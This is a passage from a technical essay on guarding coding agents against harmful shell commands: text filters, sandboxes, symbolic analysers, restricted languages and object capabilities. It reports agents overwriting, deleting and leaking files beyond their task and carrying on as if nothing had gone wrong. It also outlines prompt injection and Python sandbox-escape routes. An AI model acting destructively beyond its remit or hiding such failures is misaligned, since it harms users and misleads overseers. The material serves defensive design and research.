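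The alternative to checking the command text is often a person clicking "approve". Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests, and in August 2026 it published an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a request with a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked the same commands in 89% of cases. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was making the classifier the default. Still, the gap is so wide that a text check for everyday work probably shouldn't be judged against careful human review.

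### What 290 reports of misuse show

The main evidence against text checks comes from the study by Zhong and colleagues, who collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most (205) came from GitHub issue trackers, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a government database of security flaws. The reports cover 13 harnesses. Of the 290, 158 described harm that had occurred, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing any harm. They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action.

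Of the 207 reports of harm or a demonstrated attack, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. In 42%, there was harm outside the project the agent was working on. Among reports that made the agent's reaction clear, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%. Where it was clear whether the user could recover, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent.

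Zhong and colleagues then assigned causes to all 290 reports, often more than one per report. The model was a cause in 168, the harness in 218 and the user in 105. In 52 reports, a filter checked a command's text but misjudged its effect, either because an unblocked command did the same damage as a blocked one or because an allowed command did more than its rule was meant to permit. In 77, the harness restricted its own tools for reading and writing files, but the agent reached the same files through the shell, where the restriction didn't apply.

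The 52 reports are direct evidence of text checks failing. The 77 instead show that a harness needs some check on shell commands, and a checker that examines paths might have stopped some of them. In another 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid repeated requests, so a filter could not prompt them.

None of these numbers is a failure rate, because users rarely file a report when a filter works, and nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Codex for 61, which may reflect how many people use them and how readily those people file issues. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output. They also use the study to argue for YoloFS, their filesystem that holds an agent's changes for review. The study does show that filters fail in ordinary use as well as in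 tests designed to defeat them, and that the damage can be permanent.

### One layer among several

Defenders of text checks reply that nobody should rely on them alone. *CARE* presents its checker as a partial safeguard that complements a sandbox. The checker judges each command separately, so it can miss a series of steps that is harmful only as a whole. Guidance from the University of Vermont likewise treats Claude Code's permission rules and its sandbox as separate controls. The rules apply before a tool runs, while the sandbox uses the operating system to restrict shell commands and every process they start. OpenAI combines a mandatory sandbox, a list of permitted network destinations and automatic review for its own use of Codex.

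A sandbox also helps with the problem of rare harm, because the checker has fewer harmless commands to judge. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, only 720 of 10,000 actions needed a decision. Suppose a text checker judges only that share of a million commands, that share includes all 100 harmful ones, and the error rates from the main test of *CARE* still hold. The checker would then stop 76 harmful commands and refuse about 660 harmless ones, so one refusal in ten would be correct instead of one in 121. Both assumptions are optimistic, because a command can delete a project's files without leaving the sandbox, and commands that need to leave it are probably harder to judge than average.

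Layers help most when they fail on different commands. In the sandbox experiment, adding a model judge to the rules let more attacks through, because the judge could overrule the rules. A judge that could only add refusals would still check the same text as the rules, so both can miss harm in a script that the command only names. A sandbox without network access stops that script from sending data out, whatever the command looks like.

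## The case for analysing the script against a model of the shell

A filter can have the whole text of a script and still misjudge it, because the harm may depend on what a variable contains when the script runs. In 2015, an updater for Steam, Valve's shop for computer games, deleted every file that some of its Linux users had the right to delete. Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, trace the accident to two lines of the updater, with 342 other lines between them:

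```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

The first line is meant to find the directory that contains Steam. `$0` is the name used to start the script, for example `/opt/steam/update.sh`, and `${0%/*}` is that name without its last slash and everything after it, so `/opt/steam`. The script changes to that directory with `cd`, prints its path with `echo $PWD`, and uses `$( )` to store the output in `STEAMROOT`. The second line is meant to empty the directory to make room for the new version. But a user who is already in the directory can type `sh update.sh`. `$0` then has no slash to cut at, so `cd` receives the name of a file and fails. The `&&` runs `echo` only if `cd` succeeds, so `STEAMROOT` stays empty and the second line becomes `rm -rf /*`.

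No pattern for `rm -rf /*` matches this script, and a pattern for any deletion under a variable also matches correct scripts. Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again*, show this with a repair:

```
if [ "$(realpath "$STEAMROOT/")" != "/" ]; then
  rm -fr "$STEAMROOT"/*
fi
```

`realpath` prints a path in its standard form, so the deletion runs only if the directory isn't `/`, the root directory, which contains everything else. With `=` in place of `!=`, the deletion runs only if the directory is the root. About 65% of the most popular larger shell projects on GitHub use ShellCheck, a free tool that compares scripts with a list of suspicious patterns. ShellCheck warns about both versions, but doesn't detect that the second can only do harm.

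An analyser that computes what the lines do can tell the two versions apart. It can also cover every way of starting the script in a single analysis, whereas a trial run from another directory would have shown nothing wrong. To do this, it needs models of the shell language and of the programs that scripts call.

### Word expansion

Word expansion is the process by which the shell turns the words on a line into the arguments that a program receives. POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, prescribes four stages, which Greenberg and Blatt (2019), in *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell*, illustrate with examples:

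1. The shell replaces `~` with the home directory, variables such as `$dir` with their values, `$(command)` with whatever that command prints, and `$((2+3))` with 5.
2. It splits the results into separate words, normally at spaces, tabs and line breaks. This stage is field splitting.
3. It replaces patterns such as `*.txt` with the names of the files that match.
4. It removes the quotation marks.

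Double quotation marks switch off stages 2 and 3 for the text inside them. The following script doesn't have them where it needs them:

```
dir="old reports"
rm -r $dir
```

In `rm -r $dir`, stage 1 turns `$dir` into `old reports`, and stage 2 splits that at the space, so `rm` receives two names, `old` and `reports`. If a directory called `reports` exists, `rm` deletes it and leaves `old reports` in place. With `rm -r "$dir"`, `rm` receives one name and deletes the right directory. Because the shell matches file names after it fills in variables, a value of `old *` would make the unquoted command delete everything visible in the current directory.

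In 2001, an installer for Apple's iTunes wiped users' drives. According to Lazarek and colleagues, it contained an unquoted path similar to `$1/usr`. On a Mac with disks named `Music` and `Music 2`, if the installer ran a command such as `rm -rf $1/usr` for the second disk, the shell would split the path at the space into `/Volumes/Music` and `2/usr`, and `rm` would erase the `Music` disk.

Command substitution, the `$(command)` form, is harder to analyse because it runs code while the shell is still expanding the line, and the output can become any part of the line, including the name of the program to start. The built-in command `eval` goes further and runs a string as shell code, so an analyser can't examine the code that `eval "$x"` runs until it has the value of `x`.

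Once a program has started, the shell receives only the program's output and exit status, a number that is 0 for success. The rules of the shell language don't connect the name `rm` with deletion. The program may be written in any programming language, and often only the compiled version is on the machine.

### Smoosh, a shell that is also a definition

Greenberg and Blatt built Smoosh, which is both a working shell and an exact definition of what shell programs do. The definition is a set of rules, each of which takes the current state and the command still to run, and gives the state and the remaining command after one step. The state includes the variables, functions, running jobs, working directory and last exit status.

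Smoosh's rules for `$(command)` show how detailed its model is. The shell creates a pipe, a channel between two processes, and starts a copy of itself that runs the command and writes into the pipe. The original shell reads the pipe until it is empty and closed, strips trailing line breaks, waits for the copy to finish and records its exit status. For an ordinary command, Smoosh expands the arguments first, then the names of any files the command reads from or writes to, then the values of any variables the line sets.

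Smoosh's rules interact with the operating system through 40 operations, such as opening a file or starting a program, and each operation has two versions. One version makes real system calls, so people can use Smoosh as their shell. The other simulates the calls, and a tool uses it to display every step of a script in a web browser. The simulation includes pipes and a tree of files without contents, but it can't run external programs and it follows only one path through the script.

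Smoosh can be run, so Greenberg and Blatt could test whether the definition fits the standard. It passed all 418 tests in the official POSIX suite that don't depend on language settings. Bash failed four, dash (the small shell that Debian and Ubuntu use for system scripts) failed 20, and mksh failed 35, the most of any shell that could run the suite. Checks from the Modernish project found 16 bugs in Bash and one in Smoosh, in the parser borrowed from dash. Smoosh also passed all 161 of Greenberg and Blatt's own tests, but that is weaker evidence because they had used those tests while building it. Smoosh took more than four times as long as Bash to run the POSIX suite.

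Greenberg and Blatt also found ten bugs in the official test suite, two in a shell called yash, and three in dash, including one in arithmetic with unset variables.

A definition of "the" shell still has to make choices, because the part of the standard that covers the shell contains 70 uses of the word "unspecified". Greenberg and Blatt give this example, here on two lines:

```
f() { break; echo hi; }
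while true; do f; break; done
```

`break` leaves a loop, but shells differ on what it does inside a function that the loop calls. In this script, most shells ignore the `break` and print `hi`, while Zsh and Bash 3.2, the version that came with macOS, leave the loop at once and print nothing. If the script deleted a file instead of running `echo hi`, the file would survive in some shells and not in others. An analysis is therefore valid only for shells that behave like its model, and a harness has to establish which shell will run the script.

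### Earlier analysers

Karl Mazurak and Steve Zdancewic published ABash, the forerunner of today's analysers, in 2007. It checks Bash scripts, without running them, for common expansion mistakes, partly by estimating how many arguments a command can receive. It also tracks whether untrusted data can reach places where it could do damage. Greenberg and Blatt note that its parser and model of expansion are limited, and unlike SaSh, it doesn't work out what a script does to files.

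The CoLiS project limited its analysis to one kind of shell script, the maintainer scripts in Debian packages. Debian, a version of Linux, includes 28,814 of these scripts, which run with full rights over the machine whenever someone installs, updates or removes a package. In *Analysing installation scenarios of Debian packages*, Becker, Jeannerod and colleagues (2020) checked such scripts against Debian's written policy. Their tools first translate a script into a smaller language with an exact definition, then apply symbolic execution, which steps through a program with unknowns in place of the values it will receive. Wherever the program could go either way, the analysis follows both paths and records the conditions under which a run would take each one. A solver then eliminates the impossible paths by checking whether each path's conditions can all be true together.

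CoLiS describes a command's effect on files with formulas that relate the directory tree before the command to the tree after it. *The CoLiS Platform for the Analysis of Maintainer Scripts in Debian* calls these formulas feature tree constraints. For `mkdir /var/lib/game`, they would state that `/var/lib` exists and has no entry `game` beforehand, and that afterwards it contains an empty directory named `game` and everything else is the same.

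The project set out to check, among other things, that a script doesn't stop with an error. IRIF, a computer science institute in Paris, lists a harder property, idempotency. A script is idempotent if running it twice has the same result as running it once, which matters when an installation breaks off halfway and starts again. A script with `mkdir /var/lib/game` isn't idempotent, because `mkdir` fails on the second run, when the directory already exists, whereas `mkdir -p` accepts an existing directory.

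Becker and colleagues reported over 150 violations to Debian, and maintainers had fixed more than half by publication. If the analysis finds nothing, that is stronger evidence than a passed test, because the analysis covers every situation in the model. Jeannerod and Treinen, in *Mining Debian Maintainer Scripts*, qualify this as correctness "in an abstracted model". Their model of the shell was incomplete, and an early version passed only 8 of Smoosh's 161 tests because it didn't support features such as `break`. The analysis still found many bugs, so modelling a small part of the language can be enough if the scripts are of one kind. CoLiS could also use Debian's policy as a single specification for every script, whereas a harness has no such document for an agent's scripts.

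### The Steam updater, step by step

SaSh, a tool by Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, applies symbolic execution to shell scripts of any kind. Run on the Steam updater with a five-second time limit, it reports that line 359 deletes `/*` because `STEAMROOT` is empty.

SaSh starts with no information about the machine, so each standard variable, such as `HOME`, begins as an unknown. It also creates a map that records whether a file path is a file, a directory or deleted, and whether the script has read it.

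At the first line, SaSh replaces `${0%/*}` with a new unknown, d. SaSh has its own implementation of `cd`, and because `&&` runs `echo` only if `cd` succeeds, the analysis splits into two paths. On one, d is a directory, `echo` prints it, and `STEAMROOT` equals d. On the other, `cd` fails and prints nothing, so `STEAMROOT` is the empty string. SaSh adds the facts from each path to that path's conditions.

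The script branches explicitly at 83 points in the 342 lines in between, far too many to follow in every combination. To reduce the work, SaSh assumes that a command succeeds unless the script makes something depend on its failure. It also starts with a quick pass that follows only one side of each branch, the one with more commands that can destroy something. In `if [ -e $X ]; then rm $Y; else echo skip; fi`, the quick pass follows the `rm` side.

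At `rm`, SaSh expands the argument. It doesn't keep track of everything an unknown string could be, only of any fixed text at its start and end and of how many words it might split into. It then looks up its specification for `rm` with the options `-r` and `-f`, which has three parts. For a path p, they amount to this:

| Part | Content for `rm -rf p` |
|---|---|
| Usage assertion | p is a directory, or a file that the script has already read |
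| Postcondition on success | p is deleted |
| Postcondition on failure | no change |

A postcondition is what holds after a command. The usage assertion is a kind of precondition, something that should hold before the command, and SaSh warns if it can't be true. The condition about reading is a rough test for data loss. In `mv a x.txt; mv b x.txt`, for example, the second command overwrites the first file before anything has read it.

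SaSh applies the successful outcome to its map and checks a general rule, that a script must not delete critical paths such as `/*` or `/home`. This becomes a query to Z3, a widely used solver. On the path where `cd` failed, the conditions are:

```
STEAMROOT = ""
deleted path = STEAMROOT + "/*"
deleted path is not critical
```

No values satisfy all three, so SaSh reports the bug. On the path where `cd` succeeded, the first line is `STEAMROOT = d`. Many values of d, such as `/opt/steam`, satisfy the conditions, so SaSh reports nothing.

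SaSh warns when the rule cannot hold on a path. Its warnings are usually worth reading, but it does not guarantee safety. An analyser that did would instead have to query the solver for any values that break the rule, such as d = `/home`. Lazarek and colleagues rejected that approach because it would produce a warning for the vast majority of deletions in real scripts.

SaSh can miss a dangerous deletion, as their own repaired version of the updater shows. It puts the deletion inside `if [ "$STEAMROOT" != "" ]`, and they describe it as safe in every environment. SaSh accordingly gives no warning about it. But if someone keeps `update.sh` in the root directory and starts it there as `./update.sh`, then `${0%/*}` is `.`, `cd` succeeds, and `STEAMROOT` is `/`, which isn't empty. `rm` receives `//*`, which matches the same files as `/*`. Nobody is likely to install Steam there, but the earlier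 repair with `realpath` would have stopped even this deletion.

### What the tests show

Lazarek and colleagues collected 61 real scripts with 116 documented bugs from forums, bug trackers and well-known disasters, along with corrected versions. They ran SaSh and ShellCheck on all of them. They also rewrote the 19 scripts that ShellCheck had flagged, changing the code but not what it did. In the Steam updater, for instance, they moved the slash from the `rm` command to the end of the first line.

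| | SaSh | ShellCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Known bugs found, of 116 | 115 | 42 |
| Warnings that persisted after the bug was gone | 0 | 7 |
| Bugs found in the rewritten scripts, of 42 | 42 | 0 |

SaSh found 97 of the 115 bugs within one second and all of them within a minute. Without its shortcuts, and considering every possible command failure, it found 97 in a minute. In one Debian script, SaSh's quick pass helped it find a fatal `rm` at line 510 within 30 seconds. Without the quick pass, SaSh spent an hour stuck in a loop around a choice between 20 cases and did not reach the `rm`.

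The comparison favours SaSh in some ways. Lazarek and colleagues derived the eight kinds of misbehaviour that SaSh checks for from a review of these same scripts, so its score of 115 out of 116 is not a forecast for other scripts. They also wrote the variants to get past ShellCheck's patterns, so ShellCheck's score of zero on them is a worst case. But they counted ShellCheck's successes generously, accepting any warning related to the bug, and 18 of its 42 successes came from one script with the wrong comment symbol. The variants still show a risk of relying on patterns, because a model can evade them by accident when it writes a command in an unusual way.

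"No false positives" means only that SaSh stopped warning about each bug once the bug was gone. SaSh can still give other warnings about the same script, as it did for the Steam updater. The 119 correct scripts in the Koala benchmark would be a better test of false alarms, but Lazarek and colleagues measured only speed on them. SaSh finished 77 within a second, 110 within a minute and 116 within 15 minutes. The other three, which have many loops and file changes, were unfinished after an hour.

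The best evidence comes from outside the benchmark, where SaSh found 70 previously unreported bugs in 44 open-source projects, including PyTorch, Kubernetes and Next.js. Lazarek and colleagues checked each bug by hand and sent the maintainers a fix, and maintainers had accepted 27 of the fixes when they wrote the paper. Going by their descriptions, 22 of the 70 bugs could make a script delete the wrong files, and 12 of those are in the P4 compiler. Most of the others break an installation or hide an error. Lazarek and colleagues don't report how many warnings they discarded, or how many of the 70 bugs ShellCheck would have found. ShellCheck may well have found some, since many of them are unquoted variables, which it looks for.

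Six of the 61 scripts in the benchmark come from incidents with Claude Code, including two in which it wiped a home directory. These six scripts are one to four lines long and contain eight bugs in total. SaSh found all eight and took at most 0.12 seconds per script, which is fast enough for a harness to run it before every command.

### When the analyser finds nothing

Because SaSh under-approximates, a harness can't read its silence as approval, and the ways in which it can miss harm are quite ordinary. Take a command that agents might write when they clean up a project:

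```
cd build; rm -rf *
```

If `build` doesn't exist, `cd` fails, the shell continues, and `rm` empties the directory the agent was already in. The semicolon doesn't make `rm` depend on `cd`, so under SaSh's rule the analysis follows only the run in which `cd` succeeds. With `&&` or `||` after `cd`, SaSh would consider the failure too. A command can also partly fail. `rm a b c` may delete any combination of the three files, but in SaSh's model it deletes all or none.

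Commands without a specification are a bigger gap. A postcondition normally comes with a frame condition, which states that everything the postcondition doesn't mention stays the same. SaSh gives an unknown command an empty specification, so the frame condition covers the whole machine and SaSh treats the command as harmless. Unless someone has written a specification for `make`, `make clean` has no effect in SaSh's model, whatever is in the Makefile. An analyser that had to over-approximate would assume that an unknown command can do anything, and would have to refuse every script that contains one.

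SaSh handles `eval` only if it has the exact text that `eval` will run, and the same goes for `.`, which runs another file as part of the script. It repeats loops of unknown length only three times. It doesn't analyse code that a script sets up to run when a signal arrives, and it treats background commands as if they ran one after another. Its map of files doesn't represent which directories contain which files. These limits are reasonable in a tool for finding mistakes by well-meaning authors, but they make it easy for someone to hide a deletion from SaSh on purpose.

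The one benchmark bug that SaSh missed, in `debootstrap`, has a different cause. `debootstrap` installs a basic Debian system in a directory that the user names. Its `--print-debs` option should only print the list of packages, but in an old version it also deleted the directory. Scripts are often meant to delete a directory that the user has named, and nothing in the code shows that this user wanted only a list. SaSh can treat every such path as critical, but Lazarek and colleagues leave that setting off to avoid many false warnings.

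A harness could narrow this gap, because SaSh takes its rules as a parameter. When the request is to clean up compiled files, the harness could add a rule that every deleted path must end in `.o`, and the solver would check each deletion against it. Lazarek and colleagues haven't tried rules written for a single request, and somebody would still have to derive the rule from the request.

A harness also has information that SaSh lacks. SaSh treats `$0` and `HOME` as unknown because a script's author can't tell where the script will run, but a harness knows which machine it will run on and can supply their values. If `$0` is `update.sh`, for example, the first line of the Steam updater has only one outcome. Knowing these values makes the analysis easier and more exact, as long as the machine doesn't change before the script runs.

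The 2025 proposal by Lazarek, Jung and colleagues was more ambitious than the tool that followed. It aimed at guarantees for all possible runs and included a check on the text that passes between programs. In one of their examples, a script searches the output of `lsb_release -a`, a program that describes the Linux version, for lines that start with `desc`, but the real label is `Description`, with a capital D. The analyser would describe the form of the lines that each program can output, compute that no line from `lsb_release` can match the search, and warn that the search always comes up empty. For scripts that the analysis can't settle, they propose a monitor that stops the run before a dangerous action. A harness would then combine the analysis with a check during the run, because the analysis alone leaves too much open.

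### Where specifications could come from

An analyser is limited by its list of command specifications, which takes a lot of work to write. SaSh has a small library that experts wrote by hand. In *Caruca*, Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues (2025) give the example of a build script from htmx, a web library, that uses `rm`, `cp`, `gzip` and `uglifyjs`, which compresses JavaScript code. Each of the four analysis tools they considered, including ShellCheck, lacked a specification for at least one of these programs. People have suggested crowd-sourcing specifications, but Lamprou and colleagues point out that this hasn't happened and that the same command differs between Linux, macOS and other systems.

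Their system, Caruca, extracts specifications from manuals and from trial runs. It uses a language model only to read a command's manual page and list its options and arguments with their types. For `rm`, the model would list `-r` and `-f` as options without values, followed by one or more paths. A program then generates many ways of calling the command and pairs them with different file systems, in which the path may lead to a file, a directory or nothing. For `rm` this comes to 8,749,056 combinations, even with a limit of four options per call. In a large collection of scripts from GitHub, 99.998% of calls have at most four options.

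Caruca runs each combination in a sandbox and records the system calls and the changes to the files. For an ordinary file, the trace of `rm` consists of reading the path and deleting it. Caruca derives a specification from all the traces. Under one entry for `rm -rf`, if the path is a file, a directory or missing beforehand, it doesn't exist afterwards and the exit status is 0.

This division of labour limits the damage the language model can do. If it misreads a manual, Caruca tries the wrong options or leaves some out, but the effects in the specification still come from real runs. Across 120 commands, the model got 99.7% of options and arguments right. Caruca's specifications were correct for 59 of 60 commands that already had hand-written ones, and some contained conditions that the human authors had missed. Caruca produced a partial specification within an hour for 103 of the 120 commands,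 and within a day for all but one. Lamprou and colleagues report that Caruca already supplies the specifications for another static analyser, Shseer.

A specification derived from trial runs covers only the situations tried. Caruca never varies environment variables, although many programs behave differently depending on them, and it would miss an effect that needs five options at once. These gaps matter little for bug-finding, but a harness that relied on the frame condition would need to be sure that a command has no effects beyond those specified, and no finite number of runs establishes that.

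The method also assumes that a command's effects depend on its arguments and the files they name. That is true of `rm`, `cp` and most of the standard programs, which is probably why the method works so well on them. But `make`, `python3` and `npm install` carry out whatever instructions they find in a file or download from the internet. A trial run of `make clean` in an empty directory would correctly show that the command stops with an error and deletes nothing, but that result would be no help in Ana's project. For such programs, an analyser would have to examine the code they load, whatever language it is written in.

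## The case for restricted and capability-safe languages

SaSh and Caruca take a script as given and try to predict what it will do. A harness can also choose the language the agent writes in. Human programmers would resist this because of their habits and existing code, but a language model writes in whatever language its instructions describe. Supporters of this approach want agents to use a language in which a program's text shows its possible effects, so that nobody has to analyse arbitrary code.

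Language designers can make a program's effects easier to specify by removing features until every program in the language is easy to analyse. Or they can keep most features, remove all built-in access to files and the network, and give each program the specific objects it may use.

### Removing features

Bazel, a Google build tool like make, uses build files written in Starlark, a dialect of Python. A build file must give the same result every time, so Starlark has no access to files, the date or the time (Bazel, 2017). The definition of Starlark for the Go language also leaves out classes, exceptions and reflection (a program's ability to inspect itself as it runs).

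Bazel's version has no `while` loop, and Bazel's *Starlark Language* also rules out recursion. It keeps the `for` loop, but the loop runs through a collection that its body may not change. In Python, the following function never finishes, because the list grows by one name for every name the loop handles:

```
def copy_names(names):
    for n in names:
        names.append(n)
```

Starlark stops a program with an error if it appends to a list while looping over it. This helps ensure that every program in Bazel's Starlark ends, so the proof from the halting problem doesn't apply. In practice this guarantee is weak, because three nested loops of two billion rounds each, at a billion rounds per second, would take longer than the universe has existed.

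An application that runs Starlark programs can add its own functions, and a program's effects depend on them. Bazel, for example, adds `genrule`, which takes a Bash command for Bazel to run later. A reader can see in the build file which command Bazel will run, but its effects are as hard to determine as those of any other Bash command.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) applies the same idea to agents. It is a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. According to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, CaMeL uses two language models. One receives the user's request and writes a plan in a subset of Python that has no arbitrary `while` loops. The other reads untrusted text but has no tools, and can only return values such as an email address. CaMeL's own interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools. Nikolaou and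 colleagues give this example of a plan, which sends Bob a message:

```
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
email = query_ai_assistant(f"Extract Bob's email from: {messages}", EmailAddress)
send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

Hidden instructions in the channel can't add a fourth line to the plan, but they can make the second model return the wrong address. The interpreter therefore attaches to every value a record of its sources and permitted readers. Before it sends the message, it passes the tool's arguments and their records to a policy function, which allows or refuses the call. CaMeL calls these records capabilities. An object capability gives its holder the power to do something, but *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that CaMeL's capabilities are tags that describe values.

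CaMeL applies its policies during the run. Nikolaou and colleagues show that the small plan language also makes it possible to check a plan before any tool runs. Their system, CaMeLoT, turns the plan into a finite-state machine. The machine can continue or exit at each round of a loop, so it covers any number of rounds, including numbers that can't occur. A model checker, a program that explores all the machine's states, then tests the plan against rules. If the plan breaks a rule, the checker returns the path that breaks it, and the first model tries to repair the plan.

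A rule might require that an incident ticket, once opened, is eventually closed. As with "delete the object files", no monitor can enforce this, but CaMeLoT can reject any plan with a path that never closes the ticket. It will also reject some harmless plans because it over-approximates, and it assumes that the tool for closing tickets works.

### Sandboxing Python from the inside

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the choice of Python as a starting point, arguing that even a subset inherits Python's problems, including reflection, and recommends a new language designed for security. Python's own developers had already learned how much trouble reflection causes. In 2010, a developer called Tav published a sandbox that hid Python's sensitive features from untrusted code and challenged the core developers to break out of it, which they soon did. Victor Stinner spent three years on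 a stronger version, pysandbox, before he gave up.

The difficulty is that every Python value leads to others. This expression contains no `import` and no `open`:

```
().__class__.__base__.__subclasses__()
```

One escape from a Python sandbox starts from an empty tuple, moves to the tuple's class and then to `object`, the class from which all others derive, and lists the direct subclasses of `object`. Some of these classes lead to functions that can start programs. A sandbox built inside the interpreter has to block every such route.

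*The pysandbox project is broken* (Stinner, 2013) recounts how people kept finding holes in the sandbox. Three months after the first release, someone escaped by changing the dictionary that holds Python's built-in functions. Stinner blocked the usual ways of removing entries from a dictionary, but someone then changed the same dictionary through `dict.__init__()`. In 2013, a security challenge produced two more holes in less than a day. One used `compile()`, which takes a piece of code and the name of the file it supposedly came from. If the code was faulty, the error message showed a line of the named file, so an attacker could read any file line by line. The other used a `with` statement to obtain a traceback, Python's record of the calls in progress, and through it reached the trusted code's variables.

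Stinner concluded that a single bug anywhere in the interpreter could defeat the sandbox, and two of the interpreter's directories alone held more than 126,000 lines of C. He also concluded that the protections had made the sandbox useless for anything much more complex than `1+(2*3)`, since they forbade even deleting a dictionary entry. He recommended enclosing the whole Python process from outside, as PyPy, another implementation of Python, did. PyPy's sandbox runs untrusted code in a separate process and sends all its input and output through an outer program, which decides what to allow.

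Agent builders still restrict Python within the language, though often with another layer of isolation around it. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) describes an agent for questions about medicines whose programs can import only four modules and can't use `while`, `with`, `open` or `compile`. Because an attacker might still get around these limits through Python's objects, the agent also uses a sandbox. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents that run on small models, removes the built-in functions but recommends that serious use also involve a container, an isolated environment enforced by the operating system.

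In the discussion of Stinner's message, D'Aprano (2013) asked whether someone should build a new Python compiler designed for sandboxing from the beginning. The software company Pydantic has attempted something similar with Monty, a new interpreter for a subset of Python, written in Rust and containing none of the standard interpreter's code. Pydantic argues against starting with a complete system and locking it down, because any overlooked feature may let a program escape. A Monty program starts with no access to files, the network or environment variables, and can reach the outside only through functions that the host application supplies.

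This answers Stinner's objection about the amount of code to audit better than his objection about usefulness. When Pydantic introduced Monty, it lacked classes, `match` and `with` statements and most of the standard library. Pydantic planned to add many of these, but said Monty would probably never support third-party packages. In return, Monty starts in about 0.004 milliseconds, compared with 195 for a Docker container, by Pydantic's measurements. Pydantic reports that several people have tried to break out and failed, but adds that "real hardness comes with time and stress". It still calls Monty experimental in its documentation. Users can add an outer layer of isolation, as Willison (2026) did by running Monty inside WebAssembly, a format for running code in an enclosed environment.

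A Monty program can reach anything outside itself only through the functions it receives. This restriction, not the lack of classes, protects the host. Object capabilities turn this idea into a general method.

### Power that travels with references

These two shell commands both copy a file:

```
cp notes.txt copy.txt
cat < notes.txt > copy.txt
```

The command `cp a.txt b.txt` gives `cp` two file names, so `cp` has to open the files itself and needs the power to open any file the user might name. It has this power, called ambient authority, merely because the user started it. In `cat < a.txt > b.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes them to `cat` already open, so `cat` could do its job without the power to open anything. On an ordinary Linux system it has that power anyway, and a malicious `cat` could use it to read the user's private keys.

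An object capability, like the open file, is a reference that both identifies a resource and gives the right to use it. In *Robust Composition*, Miller (2006) addresses the problem that separately written programs, combined to cooperate, may instead interfere destructively. His solution builds on the references between objects that most programming languages already have. An object can use another only if it holds a reference to it, and no program can make a reference out of text or a number. An object may hold a reference from the start, get one by creating the other object, or receive one from its own creator or from an object that already has it. A file name is only text, so it gives no access to the file.

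This also removes a common source of mistakes. In a well-known story by the programmer Norm Hardy, a compiler had the right to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user asked it to write its output to a file in that directory that held billing records, and the compiler overwrote them. The file name didn't specify whose rights to use, so the system allowed the write under the compiler's rights, even though the user had no right to the file. With capabilities, the user would have had to pass the compiler a capability for the billing file, which the user didn't have. An agent that follows instructions hidden in a web page is in much the same position as the compiler, because it uses its owner's rights on a stranger's behalf.

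### One output file

Suppose a harness wants a script to add test results to one file and do nothing else. In JavaScript, it could prepare the file as follows:

```
function makeOutput(file) {
  let target = file;
  const out = harden({
    append: text => target.append(String(text))
  });
  const revoke = () => { target = null; };
  return { out, revoke };
}
```

The `file` object might allow reading, overwriting and deleting. The harness keeps it and gives the script only `out`, whose only method appends text. `harden` makes `out` immutable, so the script can't replace the method. Passing on a weaker version of an object is called attenuation, and it takes only a few lines of ordinary code, with no policy language or administrator.

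The harness also keeps `revoke`. Once the harness calls it, `target` no longer refers to the file, and any further `append` fails, even if the script has stored `out` or given it to another program. Miller and Shapiro report in *Paradigm Regained* that earlier analyses had "proven" revocation impossible in capability systems. They argue that those analyses considered only which references exist and how they can change. The reference to `out` still exists after revocation, and only an analysis of `out`'s behaviour can show that it no longer passes anything on.

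If the agent's code is a function `record(out)`, its parameter list limits what it can touch. The function can't read `.env`, open a connection or delete the results, and nobody has to read its body to know this. This holds under three conditions. First, the language must not provide other routes, such as a global function for opening files. Second, the objects passed to the function must not give access to more than intended. If `out` had a method that returned its parent directory, the function could reach the whole disk. Third, the function must not already hold other objects from the scope where it was defined. The harness can ensure this for agent-written code by running it in a fresh environment.

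### Hardened JavaScript

Hardened JavaScript, which Miller and others developed originally as Secure ECMAScript, provides such an environment for a language with millions of users. The software company Agoric uses it to run contracts from strangers, and the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask uses it for plug-ins.

Hardened JavaScript makes two main changes to the ordinary language. First, a call to `lockdown()` freezes the built-in objects at the start. In ordinary JavaScript, all code in a program shares these objects and can alter them, so a malicious plug-in could replace the function that adds an item to a list and receive every item the rest of the program adds with it. Second, the host program can create a compartment, which has its own set of global names. A compartment contains the harmless parts of the language, such as arithmetic and lists, but no network access, file access, clock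 or random numbers. The host adds the objects that the code may use, such as `out`.

JavaScript has `eval`, as the shell does, and a language that relies on removing features would have to leave it out. Hardened JavaScript can keep it because the code that `eval` runs has the same global names as the compartment. SaSh can't continue without the text that `eval` will run, but a compartment's authority is the same for any text. Compartments don't limit time or memory, though, and because they share one process, an endless loop in one can stall the others.

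### Authority in the types

A harness that reads only parameter lists can miss objects that a function captures from the surrounding code. For example, `text => out.append(text)` has only a text parameter, but it can write to a file through `out`. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that makes such objects visible. The agent submits programs in Scala 3, and TACIT runs only those that pass the compiler's checks.

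Scala's compiler gives every expression a type, such as `String` for text. An experimental feature called capture checking adds to the type a list of the capabilities that the value can reach, known as its capture set. The function above would have the type `String ->{out} Unit`, meaning that it takes text, returns nothing useful and may use `out`. A function of type `String -> Unit` can use no capabilities, and Odersky and colleagues call it pure. The capture set includes every capability that a given run will use, and possibly some that it won't.

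An agent could tidy up a project with this program:

```
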